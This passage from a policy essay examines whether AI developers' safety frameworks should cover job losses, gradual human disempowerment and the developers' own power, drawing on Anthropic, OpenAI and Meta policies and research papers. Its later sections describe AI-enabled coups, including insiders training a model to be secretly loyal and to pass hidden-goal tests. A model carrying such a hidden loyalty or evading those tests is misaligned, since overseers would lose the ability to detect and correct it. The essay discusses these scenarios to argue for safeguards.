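However, the same paper says that developers could use safety cases for other risks. Its definition of catastrophe includes serious disruption to "the social and political order", which mass unemployment could plausibly cause. Safety cases about weapons also depend on facts about the outside world, such as who will sell DNA to a novice, and Karnofsky himself writes that "No AI risk is only about AI".

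Still, a developer worried about weapons can argue that the model will reliably refuse to help, and that argument mostly doesn't depend on outside facts. No such argument exists for jobs once the model is good enough. This is probably the defenders' best point, and it also applies to market concentration, but not to every kind of power that developers might gain. A company could write an ordinary safety case about its own executives, based on who can access the unrestricted models and who reads the logs. Anthropic recommends that developers make roughly that argument once AI can automate research, by showing that even insiders "with maximal levels of access" would get little help in causing a catastrophe.

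### A company's remit

A developer that could control how many jobs its models replaced would have to decide how many claims-processing jobs a country should give up for cheaper insurance, and voters have no say in who runs the company. Shah and colleagues make a milder version of this point when they write that even deciding what counts as a solution may need "a broader political discussion involving multiple stakeholders". Developers could not easily settle the matter among themselves, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products to protect jobs would restrict supply, and antitrust law generally forbids such agreements.

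The Frontier Model Forum suggests that the risks covered by frontier safety frameworks are "generally acknowledged across jurisdictions", and some already have international laws or norms behind them. Governments broadly agree, for example, that their citizens should not make nerve agents. The Forum says that views of the harm from other AI risks may depend on culture. It also argues that sorting risks by severity lets companies focus on those with the greatest likelihood and impact.

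The claim about wide recognition is weaker than it sounds. Governments count their unemployed and treat a sudden rise as bad news, and more than a hundred countries have competition laws. They disagree about the remedy. The Forum lists autonomous AI behaviour as one of three areas of emerging consensus, yet it calls this area "entirely novel" and says it has no established methods of assessment. If broad agreement about a harm were the test, unemployment would meet it more easily than an AI system that rapidly improves itself.

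The Forum's case would be stronger if it rested on remedies. Developers and governments broadly agree that if a model can design a pathogen, almost no one should have access to that ability. But reasonable people disagree about whether to slow down automation, subsidise wages or let the labour market adjust, so a company that built one of these policies into its release decisions would be taking a side.

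But releasing the model also takes a side. Anthropic says its policy explains how it aims to ensure that, for the world as a whole, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs", and it must explain in its Risk Reports why the benefits justify the risks. Cheaper insurance is presumably one of those benefits, but the policy doesn't cover the claims processor's lost wage as a risk. A company that says it has no mandate to judge the effects on employment should be careful about claiming a mandate to judge the gains from the same sales. Defenders can answer that the comparison is only meant to stop catastrophes and that governments can tax the gains afterwards to compensate the losers, though that leaves the problem for governments to solve.

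### Keeping the document sharp

A narrow scope also helps inside a company, because a short list of measures is easier for employees to remember and harder for a manager to ignore. Anthropic wants to keep its policy "focused on our most central measures" against the catastrophic risks it prioritizes. It wrote this mainly to explain why legal duties go into separate documents, but the same reasoning supports leaving out jobs.

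Karnofsky says frontier safety frameworks originally had three goals: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about what the risks are. A voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal. Stopping the misuse of models for weapons involved many teams at Anthropic with different bosses and priorities. Engineers had to build filters into live products and keep them cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, or made sure that partner companies selling the model used the same filters. Karnofsky believes this work happened because the policy had made preventing such misuse a public goal. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but he takes it as proof that a policy can improve work a company would otherwise have done badly.

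He thinks the approach worked because the goal was ambitious but achievable. The next level of the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers, and he saw no way to do that within a couple of years without something close to a pause, so the urgency disappeared. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models had not reached the relevant thresholds, because finding otherwise would have obliged the company to stop. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, however.

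A threshold for job losses would probably have the same problem, but worse. Anthropic's staff could not meet a target for national employment, however hard they worked. The company's revenue depends on its models being good at paid work, so staff would also be under pressure to report that the models were less capable than the sales team was telling customers. Karnofsky warns that unreasonable commitments can also lead people to satisfy the wording and forget the purpose, and can turn them against safety measures in general.

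His account is one insider's, and it concerns goals that were too hard, which is slightly different from a document covering too much. Some frameworks already cover more than the usual list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a minority include social harms such as child sexual exploitation, and that several developers added sections in 2025, including some on harmful manipulation. Nobody seems to have shown that these additions weakened the rest of the frameworks.

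Wanting to focus also doesn't determine which risks a company should focus on. Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta's first framework left out automated AI research, although OpenAI included it under very similar criteria. Meta could also explain in a paragraph which test each excluded harm fails, without taking anything away from its work on weapons.

### Leaving it to governments

One argument for leaving these problems to governments is that they have powers no company has. A developer's safeguards apply only to its own models, but a government can tax every firm that gains from automation and pay unemployment benefits without establishing whose model replaced the worker. An antitrust agency can demand documents from all the firms in a market, block a merger or ask a court to break up a company. Governments can sometimes act quickly, too. In March 2020, within weeks of the first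 pandemic layoffs, the US Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits.

The companies are not simply leaving governments to get on with it. Anthropic now publishes two sets of proposals for lawmakers, one on disruption to the labour market and another on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, so the division in its own safety policy also runs through its advice to governments. In the first, Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), the company writes that "We are not seeking job displacement" and that it is working to prevent or minimise it. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, summarises the plan as three tiers:

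- Capital accounts, which would give people a stake in the gains, and wage insurance, which typically makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job. Anthropic proposes both for now.
- Expanded unemployment insurance, if joblessness reaches the level of a recession.
- Payments resembling a universal basic income, along with new kinds of tax, if unemployment goes beyond anything seen before.

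Dario Amodei has personally made similar suggestions. Fortune (2026) reports that he called for better data on displacement and incentives to keep people in work, and suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes could fund a basic income. Such taxes would presumably cost Anthropic and its shareholders money, so the proposal is more than a gesture. Anthropic had earlier published narrower ideas from outside experts, including several tax reforms. One would remove the $5,250 limit on tax-free education assistance from employers, which would make retraining workers cheaper relative to laying them off.

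Anthropic also funds research. Its Economic Futures Program gives grants and free use of its models to people studying AI's effects on work, and its Economic Index tracks how different occupations use AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* announced a further $350 million in June 2026, including $200 million for a fund to support large trials of promising public policies. Anthropic expects most projects to cost between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund could support about 7 to 40 of them. According to the Windfall Trust, OpenAI has also compared how individuals, businesses and its own employees use its models, and found that the more senior and intensive users mostly hand work to its coding agent.

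All of this may help workers more than a threshold would, but it lacks the parts that make a framework binding. Anthropic's three tiers do contain thresholds, set at levels of unemployment, and they have the same if-then form as its safety policy. But when unemployment reaches the second tier, Congress is supposed to expand benefits, and Anthropic doesn't have to do anything about its models. If the Economic Index showed next month that customers had begun to hand over whole jobs instead of parts of them, the company would probably publish the finding and might pay for a trial of wage insurance, but it would have no duty to add a safeguard or delay its next release.

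### If governments are slow

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it complained that government action on AI safety "has moved slowly" and that the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. If slow governments are a reason for companies to adopt voluntary rules about weapons, they also seem to be a reason to adopt rules about jobs.

Defenders of a narrow scope argue that companies had to invent a procedure for models that help novices make pathogens because no agency had one, whereas unemployment insurance has existed for generations. Existing remedies for job loss can still fall short. Anthropic has reviewed 56 randomised US studies of job training, one of the most popular responses to automation. For every 100 people offered a place, the training cost about $1.3 million and only two or three more people ended up in work. The government got back more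 than half of the money through higher taxes and lower benefit payments, and average earnings rose by roughly $1,000 a year. Retraining helps, but a government that relied on it to absorb a large shock would leave most displaced workers no better off.

Speed is a more serious difficulty. Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside partly because they unfold so slowly that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" them. Yet they also consider it plausible that very capable AI will arrive by 2030, and that automated research will then speed up progress until people have very little time to notice problems and react. They cite a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes a median of three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to being able to automate nearly all of it. Employers would take longer than that to reorganise, so jobs would disappear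 more slowly than the model implies. Even so, if dangerous capabilities may arrive too fast for ordinary institutions, it is hard to argue that those institutions will have plenty of time to deal with the effects on work.

Defenders can also argue that the frameworks already provide early warning of job losses. Karnofsky left some capabilities off his list because another item would give early warning of them. The most likely cause of a sudden collapse in employment is a sudden acceleration in AI research, which most of the frameworks already track, so signs of that acceleration would also warn of trouble in the labour market. However, the measures that follow such a warning address other risks. In Anthropic's policy, they include stronger security, closer monitoring of staff and AI systems, and checks on whether the models have acquired dangerous goals. It would be useful for a government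 to learn from a public report that the pace of research had changed, but nobody would have to do anything for the people about to lose their jobs.

Relying on governments makes the least sense when the concern is the developers' own power. If a company's model replaces claims processors, the government can pay them benefits without the company's cooperation. But restraining the company may be much harder if the government's ministries and armed forces depend on the company's models.

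## The case that a narrow scope distorts what counts as safety

Defenders of a narrow scope focus on what a developer can usefully do, while critics worry about how the developers' list of dangers will change everyone's idea of safety once it becomes the standard one. Suppose a company tests a new model for help with pathogens, cyberattacks and automated research, finds it below every threshold, and releases it as safe. Over the next three years, insurers, banks and law firms use it to cut a fifth of their office staff. Nobody has broken a rule and the framework has worked as written, but the people who lost their jobs might be surprised to learn that the model had passed a safety review.

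Cases like this prompt three complaints, which people often treat as one. The first is that the public hears "safe" and assumes somebody has checked for every serious harm. The second is that money and staff go to the dangers the frameworks list. The third is that legislators who need a definition of AI risk copy the one companies have already written. Any of these could be true without the others. For instance, a carefully worded press release might correct the public's assumption but wouldn't move researchers to a new subject, and a legislature could pass a broad law even if every company kept a short list.

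Anthropic's original policy defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model". In an early version of the critique, *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objected that "directly" leaves out harms with many contributing causes, such as misinformation that slowly destroys trust in democratic institutions. She also objected to "an AI model", because models that are harmless enough alone can cause harm together, for example by automating several industries at once. Anthropic now uses broader language, but it and its rivals still mostly test one model at a time. Kasirzadeh suggested simulating how models interact, though she doubted that the results could be relied on as the only safeguard.

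### Putting work at the centre of AI safety

The complaint about resources is the main subject of *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, a 2025 position paper by Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, researchers at the University of Utah, the Allen Institute for AI and Stony Brook University. The paper argues that the field concentrates on harmful content, manipulation, weapons and rogue systems, when the greatest immediate risk may be that people lose their economic dignity and their say over their own working lives.

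Hazra and colleagues argue that competition makes automation move faster than workers can adapt, because developers race to release models and employers buy whatever does skilled work most cheaply. As AI increases the supply of a skill, they say, workers with that skill lose bargaining power and income shifts to those who own the technology. They compare AI companies to "extractive institutions", the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's term for arrangements that concentrate wealth and power in a few hands.

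The damage then spreads beyond the people who lose their jobs. In standard economic theory, people can roughly predict their lifetime earnings, so they save in good years and draw on their savings in retirement. If AI makes careers unpredictable, households have to save more out of caution or spend only what they earn each month. Students who rely on AI may also learn less, and writers and artists may earn less because models trained on their work compete with them. Poorer countries may end up buying AI systems they have little part in building.

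Hazra and colleagues use Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks to answer the objection that AI safety should deal only with catastrophes. Decisive risks include a sudden AI takeover. In accumulative risks, smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock. On this view, job losses could be one route to a catastrophe.

This is the weakest step in the paper. Hazra and colleagues compare the process to the Industrial Revolution, but they don't show how unemployment would lead to collapse or estimate how likely that is. They cite a fall of about a fifth in online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared, which is evidence of disruption in one market, not of societal collapse. They also raise the objection that markets will create new kinds of work, as they did after earlier waves of automation, but leave it largely unanswered.

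Their six recommendations are more modest than the paper's title suggests.

| Recommendation | Who would mainly have to act |
|---|---|
| Expand unemployment insurance, safety nets and retraining | Governments |
| Open up training data and models, to increase competition | Developers and researchers |
| Hold people accountable for whether AI wrote a text | Schools, universities and conferences |
| Require watermarks in AI output | Governments and developers |
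| Disclose training data and pay royalties to creators | Governments and developers |
| Give workers a larger part in lobbying and policymaking | Unions, developers and policymakers |

The royalty proposal is the most technical. It would use the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide payments among rights holders according to how much each one's work contributes to the model's output.

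None of the six is a capability threshold. Hazra and colleagues want AI researchers to think about job displacement when they build automated systems, but they don't ask developers to hold back a model that could cause it. They doubt that slowing AI progress would work, since development would probably move elsewhere. Defenders of a narrow scope make a similar argument. The paper therefore makes a better case for a broader research field and stronger public policy than for adding job losses to a framework.

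Open models, recommended as a remedy for market concentration, could also make the listed dangers worse. They might weaken the largest companies, but once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone with the skill can remove its refusals. The model could then help the terrorist in OpenAI's biological example.

### Losing influence without a catastrophe

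In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain much of the mechanism that is missing from the paper on work. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tries to seize power and capabilities improve steadily.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies and governments serve people at all, however imperfectly. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on people. Roughly 60% of US economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate how much this dependence matters, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

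AI then takes over more of the work, and competition makes that hard to resist. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't. A government that keeps people in charge of its defence or economic planning may fear falling behind another country. Workers see less reason to train for jobs they expect to disappear, and without that training they are easier to replace.

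As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. Strikes lose their force when an employer can run the business without the strikers. The government comes to rely on taxing AI profits instead of workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not. Elections could continue while their results matter less and less.

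If the government responds to job losses by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, people can still buy food and housing, but they rely on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies that have grown rich from automation can also spend money to change laws and public opinion in ways that make them richer. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's economic, political and cultural losses would therefore reinforce each other.

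In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are prosperous, perhaps more than ever, but have little say over where their civilisation goes. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, which Kulveit and colleagues think could plausibly end in human extinction. Every AI system involved in these outcomes might be doing exactly what its owner asked.

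*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their effective influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Formal authority could survive both losses, as when a parliament still votes but can no longer change anything important. The paper represents effective human agency as a number from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that any score requires value judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

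### Why a test for sudden harm would miss it

Suppose labour's share of US output fell by two percentage points a year, from 60% to 20% over twenty years. If ten developers each released two models a year, each release would account on average for a tenth of a percentage point of the decline. A developer testing any one of these models would find that it did office work slightly better than the last. People would lose control gradually, without an attack or an escape.

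Permanent disempowerment could meet Meta's and OpenAI's written criteria. Both companies require a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, and permanent disempowerment is irremediable by definition. It would also be severe and new. But people could reverse most of the steps towards it as they happened, so an assessor who looked only at the next release would leave the risk out, while one who looked at the end of the process would include it. Meta's remark about gradual harms suggests that it would look only at the next release, although its list of emerging risks suggests the opposite.

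Measurement is the harder problem. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much of the most popular culture still comes from people. These measures describe a whole society, so a developer could contribute data from its own customers but couldn't find the answers by questioning a model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly argues that gradual loss of control has no single agent or defining event, so it would have to be managed largely downstream, through how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met.

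### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The most probing objection comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of admittedly rough notes on the paper. It points out that if AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax more than half of it and give it to people. The leaders of the main AI powers and companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have every reason to act on the answer. This last step assumes that AI is well aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. The notes estimate that everyone losing power in such a world is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, but they present this figure as a guess.

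This objection is a weaker defense of the frameworks than it first appears. According to the same notes, it is fairly convincing that most people could lose their influence while a small group of owners and officials kept theirs. That outcome is not on the frameworks' lists either. If the objection is right, gradual disempowerment probably doesn't need its own category, but the concentration of power becomes more important.

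Kulveit and colleagues would also question how secure the owners are. Property has value only while a state enforces the owner's rights, so people who lived on dividends would rely heavily on a government that had little need for them. A worker who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, but a shareholder who lost their shares in a fully automated economy could not.

Another objection is that a slow process gives people time to respond. A coup might be over before anyone understood it, whereas gradual disempowerment would show up in wages, tax receipts and the running of public offices, and people could use AI to help them work out what to do. This is persuasive about the early years, because workers and voters have plenty of leverage while wages still make up half of national income. It is less persuasive about later years, because the process would be weakening the groups expected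 to respond. Kulveit and colleagues add that anyone who holds back for the common good may lose out to someone who doesn't.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects from a social-science perspective that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and omit feedback that slows or reverses a trend. People who see their livelihoods disappearing will organise, strike, vote and sometimes riot. They may do so before the technology is ready, just as customers who merely expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls a break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI a "social singularity". His argument suggests that a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but what he expects instead may include major social conflict, which the frameworks don't track as a consequence of automation.

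It is also unclear whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes that people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so well-aligned systems might govern in people's interests better than people do themselves. Whether that would be a loss depends on how much people value making their own decisions, which no capability test can measure.

### How experts rank these risks

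A coherent argument is not enough to justify including a risk alongside biological weapons in a safety framework. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

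For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable but less tangible, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and then assuming that both would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

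On the first assumption, experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of catastrophic harm (uncertainty range 12–25%), against 21% for weapons and cyberattacks (15–28%). The two ranges mostly overlap. With precautions, the estimates fell to 11% and 12%. Inequality and unemployment was also at 11% with precautions, one of only five risks still above 10%. When the whole panel chose their three greatest concerns, the most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27%) and power centralisation (24%).

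So these experts did not see concentrated power as a lesser problem that could wait until the weapons had been dealt with. The percentages themselves deserve more caution:

- Only 80 of the 272 claimed expertise in power centralisation, and 66 in inequality and unemployment. People who specialise in a danger may well worry about it more than others do.
- The panel consisted of AI risk specialists and not of forecasters with a track record. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do.
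- The category of power centralisation also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some experts may have been thinking mainly of inequality.
- The financial bar for a catastrophe is low for a harm that spreads across the economy. Even a 2% cut in US wages would clear it, if an expert counted lost wages as losses.

When asked who should deal with these risks, experts gave the most responsibility for nearly all of them to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers. Although this seems to support broader frameworks, Saeri and colleagues write that market structure and the distribution of income belong to competition policy, labour protections and governance "rather than developer safety teams". Defenders of a narrow scope can therefore cite the study to argue that structural problems are not the job of those teams, even though it also gives critics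 evidence of how serious the risks are.

The International AI Safety Reports, which a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes for governments, sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first full report, in January 2025, covered labour markets and market concentration under systemic risks. The 2026 edition kept labour markets and added risks to human autonomy, but no longer gave market concentration its own section. Both editions treat job losses as part of AI safety, alongside pathogens and cyberattacks.

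A more recent assessment, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by experts from Chinese institutions and one from Cambridge, describes the current harm from structural risks, including those to employment, as limited but accumulating. It recommends long-term monitoring and early adjustment for these risks, but tests before release and thresholds set in advance for dangers that are urgent, widespread and hard to reverse. These judgements are qualitative, but they show that an assessor can list employment and weapons risks together without recommending the same procedure for both.

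### What company leaders warn about

AI company leaders have made many of the same points as their critics. In January 2026 Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers powerful AI could bring within a few years. It covers economic disruption and the seizure of power alongside rogue AI and biological weapons. Amodei repeats his warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and names AI companies among the actors that might abuse their power.

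A month later Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. If half of entry-level office jobs did disappear, the new text would not require the company to publish an assessment, add a safeguard or delay a model.

OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework also leaves out the economic effects that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted. He wrote in 2021 that AI would shift power from labour to capital, and that most people would end up worse off if public policy did not adapt. In June 2025, two months after the company published the framework, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that whole classes of jobs would go away. He also expected the world to become rich enough, quickly enough, to consider policies that had never been possible before.

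These warnings are weak evidence about what will happen, because a chief executive who predicts that AI will replace junior staff is also promoting the product to employers. The gap between the warnings and the safety frameworks does not prove bad faith, since Amodei and Altman can sincerely believe that unemployment is a grave danger and that governments should handle it.

Job losses fail the criteria that Meta and OpenAI use mainly because they are slow and repairable. But losing half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years, as forecast, is not obviously slow, and it would leave governments little time to prepare a remedy. Either the forecast is overstated or the companies' reason for leaving jobs out is weaker than it was when they wrote it.

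### Whether another document would do

The defenders' best reply is that a risk can be grave and still belong outside a safety framework. In England, for example, one public body, the MHRA, decides whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell, and another, NICE, decides whether the health service should pay for it. Nobody takes this to mean that the MHRA is hiding the price of drugs or that price is unimportant. But when NICE recommends a treatment in a formal appraisal, the health service normally has to fund it within a fixed period. A separate document about AI and jobs would need comparable force to answer all the critics' complaints.

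There is little evidence on how the public understands "safe" when an AI company uses it, and of the four companies only Google puts "safety" in its framework's title. Even so, anyone who reads Anthropic's stated aim that benefits should exceed costs could reasonably assume that the costs include job losses. Anthropic could answer this complaint about language fairly easily by adding a sentence that says its assessment excludes employment and market power, and where it deals with them.

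The complaint about resources is harder to answer, partly because the defenders' own evidence supports it. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with improving the company's safeguards against weapons. If including a danger in the policy improves the safeguards against it, leaving one out presumably means weaker safeguards. Anthropic's $350 million commitment to economic research and policy trials shows that a company can fund work on a danger without setting a threshold for it. But most of that money will pay for work outside the company, and the staff who design and release models have no new duty under the commitment.

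A second document could create such duties without implying that a developer controls the labour market. It might name an executive responsible for the subject and set a trigger, such as a given share of customers handing whole jobs to its models instead of separate tasks. Once that share was reached, the company would have to publish its data and warn labour ministries before the next release. For gradual disempowerment, the company could report how often its business customers let models make important decisions without human review. These measures would fit the monitoring that the World Internet Conference recommends and avoid the false precision of a safety case about national employment.

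Legislators have already built on the companies' safety frameworks, and a voluntary policy on jobs would have the same influence only if legislators paid it as much attention. However, a narrow AI law need not leave harms to workers and competition unregulated, because employment and competition law already exist outside AI statutes. Existing institutions are more likely to miss gradual disempowerment, because no labour ministry or antitrust agency is responsible for checking whether a government still depends on its citizens.

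## The case that developers exempt their own power

Under a frontier safety framework, the developer lists the dangers, tests its own models for them and approves the result, whereas labour ministries and antitrust agencies are separate from the companies whose effects they monitor. If the developer is itself one of the dangers, the people writing the list have the most reason to leave it off.

Developers could exempt their own power without anyone having bad motives. Suppose a company's safety staff are drafting threat models for the next version of their framework. They can easily write about a terrorist with a laboratory. But to describe a chief executive who blackmails a senator, they would have to put something close to an accusation against their boss into a document that the boss must approve. Most people would avoid that and work on other threats instead.

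OpenAI's Preparedness Framework fits this account fairly well. OpenAI considers two main ways a model could cause severe harm, a malicious user and a misaligned model, and lists safeguards for each in a separate table. It discusses people inside the company mostly under security, where it promises to limit and log access to its strongest models and to have several people approve changes to critical systems. Those controls would hinder an engineer who wanted to copy a model, but they would do less to stop a chief executive, who could order the engineer to change the controls.

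### Who decides

Anthropic and OpenAI publish enough about their procedures to show who makes each decision. "The Trust" in the table is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company. Anthropic set it up to choose a majority of the company's directors.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report and collect colleagues' criticism | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints for one-year terms |
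| Who makes the final decision? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names |
| What can the board do? | It must approve some Risk Reports, and the executives inform it of the rest | It can review a decision, demand reports and reverse the decision |
| When do outsiders review the work? | When a highly capable model's public report omits important information, or when the Trust asks | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available |
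| Who changes the policy? | The board, on a proposal from the two executives and after consulting the Trust | The leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation |

OpenAI's leaders choose the advisory group's chair and can act without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". That leaves the board as the main check, but a board can have the legal power to remove a chief executive and still be unable to make the removal last. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and within five days Altman was on his way back with a largely new board.

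Anthropic spreads authority a little more widely. The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are already about as dangerous. But the executives make the case for going ahead, so they largely determine whether it needs this extra approval. They could avoid it by claiming that the model is safe whatever rivals do, though that claim is harder to defend in public.

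Outside reviewers can criticise Anthropic's decisions but can't stop them. Anthropic rules out anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with someone there, and the Trust must approve the choice. The reviewers receive the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, by which time the board and the Trust may have finished their own review. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were wise.

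Employees may be a better check, since a plot would probably need some of them. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could see fully unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic then narrowed that group to at least 200 people, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Restricting access is ordinary good security, but it leaves fewer people able to notice that something is wrong.

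A company can also rewrite its own rules. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the February 2026 rewrite "broke promises that many people relied upon". Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, so whether it broke a promise depends on how far readers were entitled to rely on the earlier text. Either way, outsiders who had planned around that text could not enforce it.

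The companies do sometimes reach conclusions that hurt them commercially. When OpenAI decided in August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it told the public the next day. Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Both cases count in favour of self-regulation, and they suggest that the conflict of interest over ordinary safety decisions is manageable, at least some of the time. But when a company delays a release, it loses sales while its leaders keep their access to the model, which is stronger than the one everyone else can use.

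### How a few people could use AI to seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe what leaders with that kind of access might do. They argue that coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and that AI could make most of those people unnecessary.

The simplest way to get around people who might refuse an illegal order is to replace them with AI systems that obey one leader. If a president's office, police and army ran largely on such systems, nobody would be left to refuse. Heads of state are better placed to do this than companies, because they already command these institutions and can present each step as modernisation.

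Someone at an AI company could instead train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model would behave normally for its customers, possibly including the armed forces, until the coup began. If the company used it to help build later models, it might pass the loyalty on. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview on an AI research podcast, Davidson says that the staff best placed to do this are those who shape a model's personality and goals late in training. They could add a stage of training and not report it. If they could also read the tests that colleagues use to check models for hidden goals, they could train the model to pass without those colleagues' help. Davidson therefore wants companies to keep the two teams' work separate.

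A company's leaders could also gain power by having abilities that nobody else has. With an unreleased model far better than any other at hacking, strategy and weapons design, a handful of people might outmatch institutions with thousands of staff. This advantage grows with the gap between a company's internal models and the ones it sells.

The proposed safeguards follow from these mechanisms. Developers would forbid their models to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including their own executives and government customers. They would audit models for secret loyalties, restrict and log internal use, tell outsiders what their strongest systems can do, and give several independent groups access to the same capabilities. Governments would buy AI from more than one supplier and refuse any system that obeys an individual official instead of the law.

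Much of this would fit into an existing framework. Anthropic and OpenAI already look for signs that a model has acquired dangerous goals by accident, and they could use many of the same methods to look for goals that someone at the company deliberately put there. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, similarly argues that transparency, model evaluations and whistleblower protections, which people mostly want to help control AI, would also make a plot harder to hide.

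### How likely this is

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a number he called "very made up". The estimate covers coups by a president as well as by a company. He thinks it fairly likely that very few companies will build superintelligent AI and that their leaders will use it to gain some extra influence. As an example, he says Elon Musk changed the instructions for Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, so that it would promote political views Musk liked.

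Davidson is less sure that somebody would attempt something as extreme as a secret loyalty, or that it would work. He gives each step about a 40% chance, which makes 16% for both (0.4 × 0.4), and the other uncertainties bring the total down to about 10%. If each step had a 20% chance, the figure for both would be only 4%. Davidson also wonders whether 10% is too low, since it may be right to add the chances of a company coup and a government coup. The estimate is useful mainly for showing which steps people disagree about.

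The technical step is hard for a company. Armies will probably use hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, rather than a chatbot that controls every drone and vehicle directly. The plotters' model would have to help design those systems so that the plotters could eventually control all of them, while engineers and other AI systems checked the designs for flaws. AXRP's guest points out that armed forces already worry about Chinese spies in AI companies, so they have reason to look for sabotage. He says the whole task "might just turn out not to be doable".

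Rival suppliers make seizing power harder still. A company with secretly loyal models in half of an army would have to worry about the half that runs on a competitor's models. A plotter who relied on AI to seize power would also have few people to check whether the AI was following the plan, so anyone who took the danger of misaligned AI seriously would have a selfish reason to hesitate.

These are good reasons to doubt the higher estimates, but they don't justify leaving the danger out of a framework. The companies' own criteria require a pathway to severe harm to be plausible, not probable. Their frameworks cover biological weapons even though nobody has shown that a novice would succeed in making a pathogen with a model's help.

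A written policy would work mainly on the people around a chief executive, because a chief executive prepared to overthrow a government would readily ignore it. If an engineer knows that nobody may switch off the logs on the strongest model without a second approval, a request to do it without one is a warning sign. Without the rule, it would look like another odd request from a busy executive. Such rules can't make a plot impossible, but they can force the plotters to involve more people or reveal themselves earlier.

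### Anthropic's partial exception

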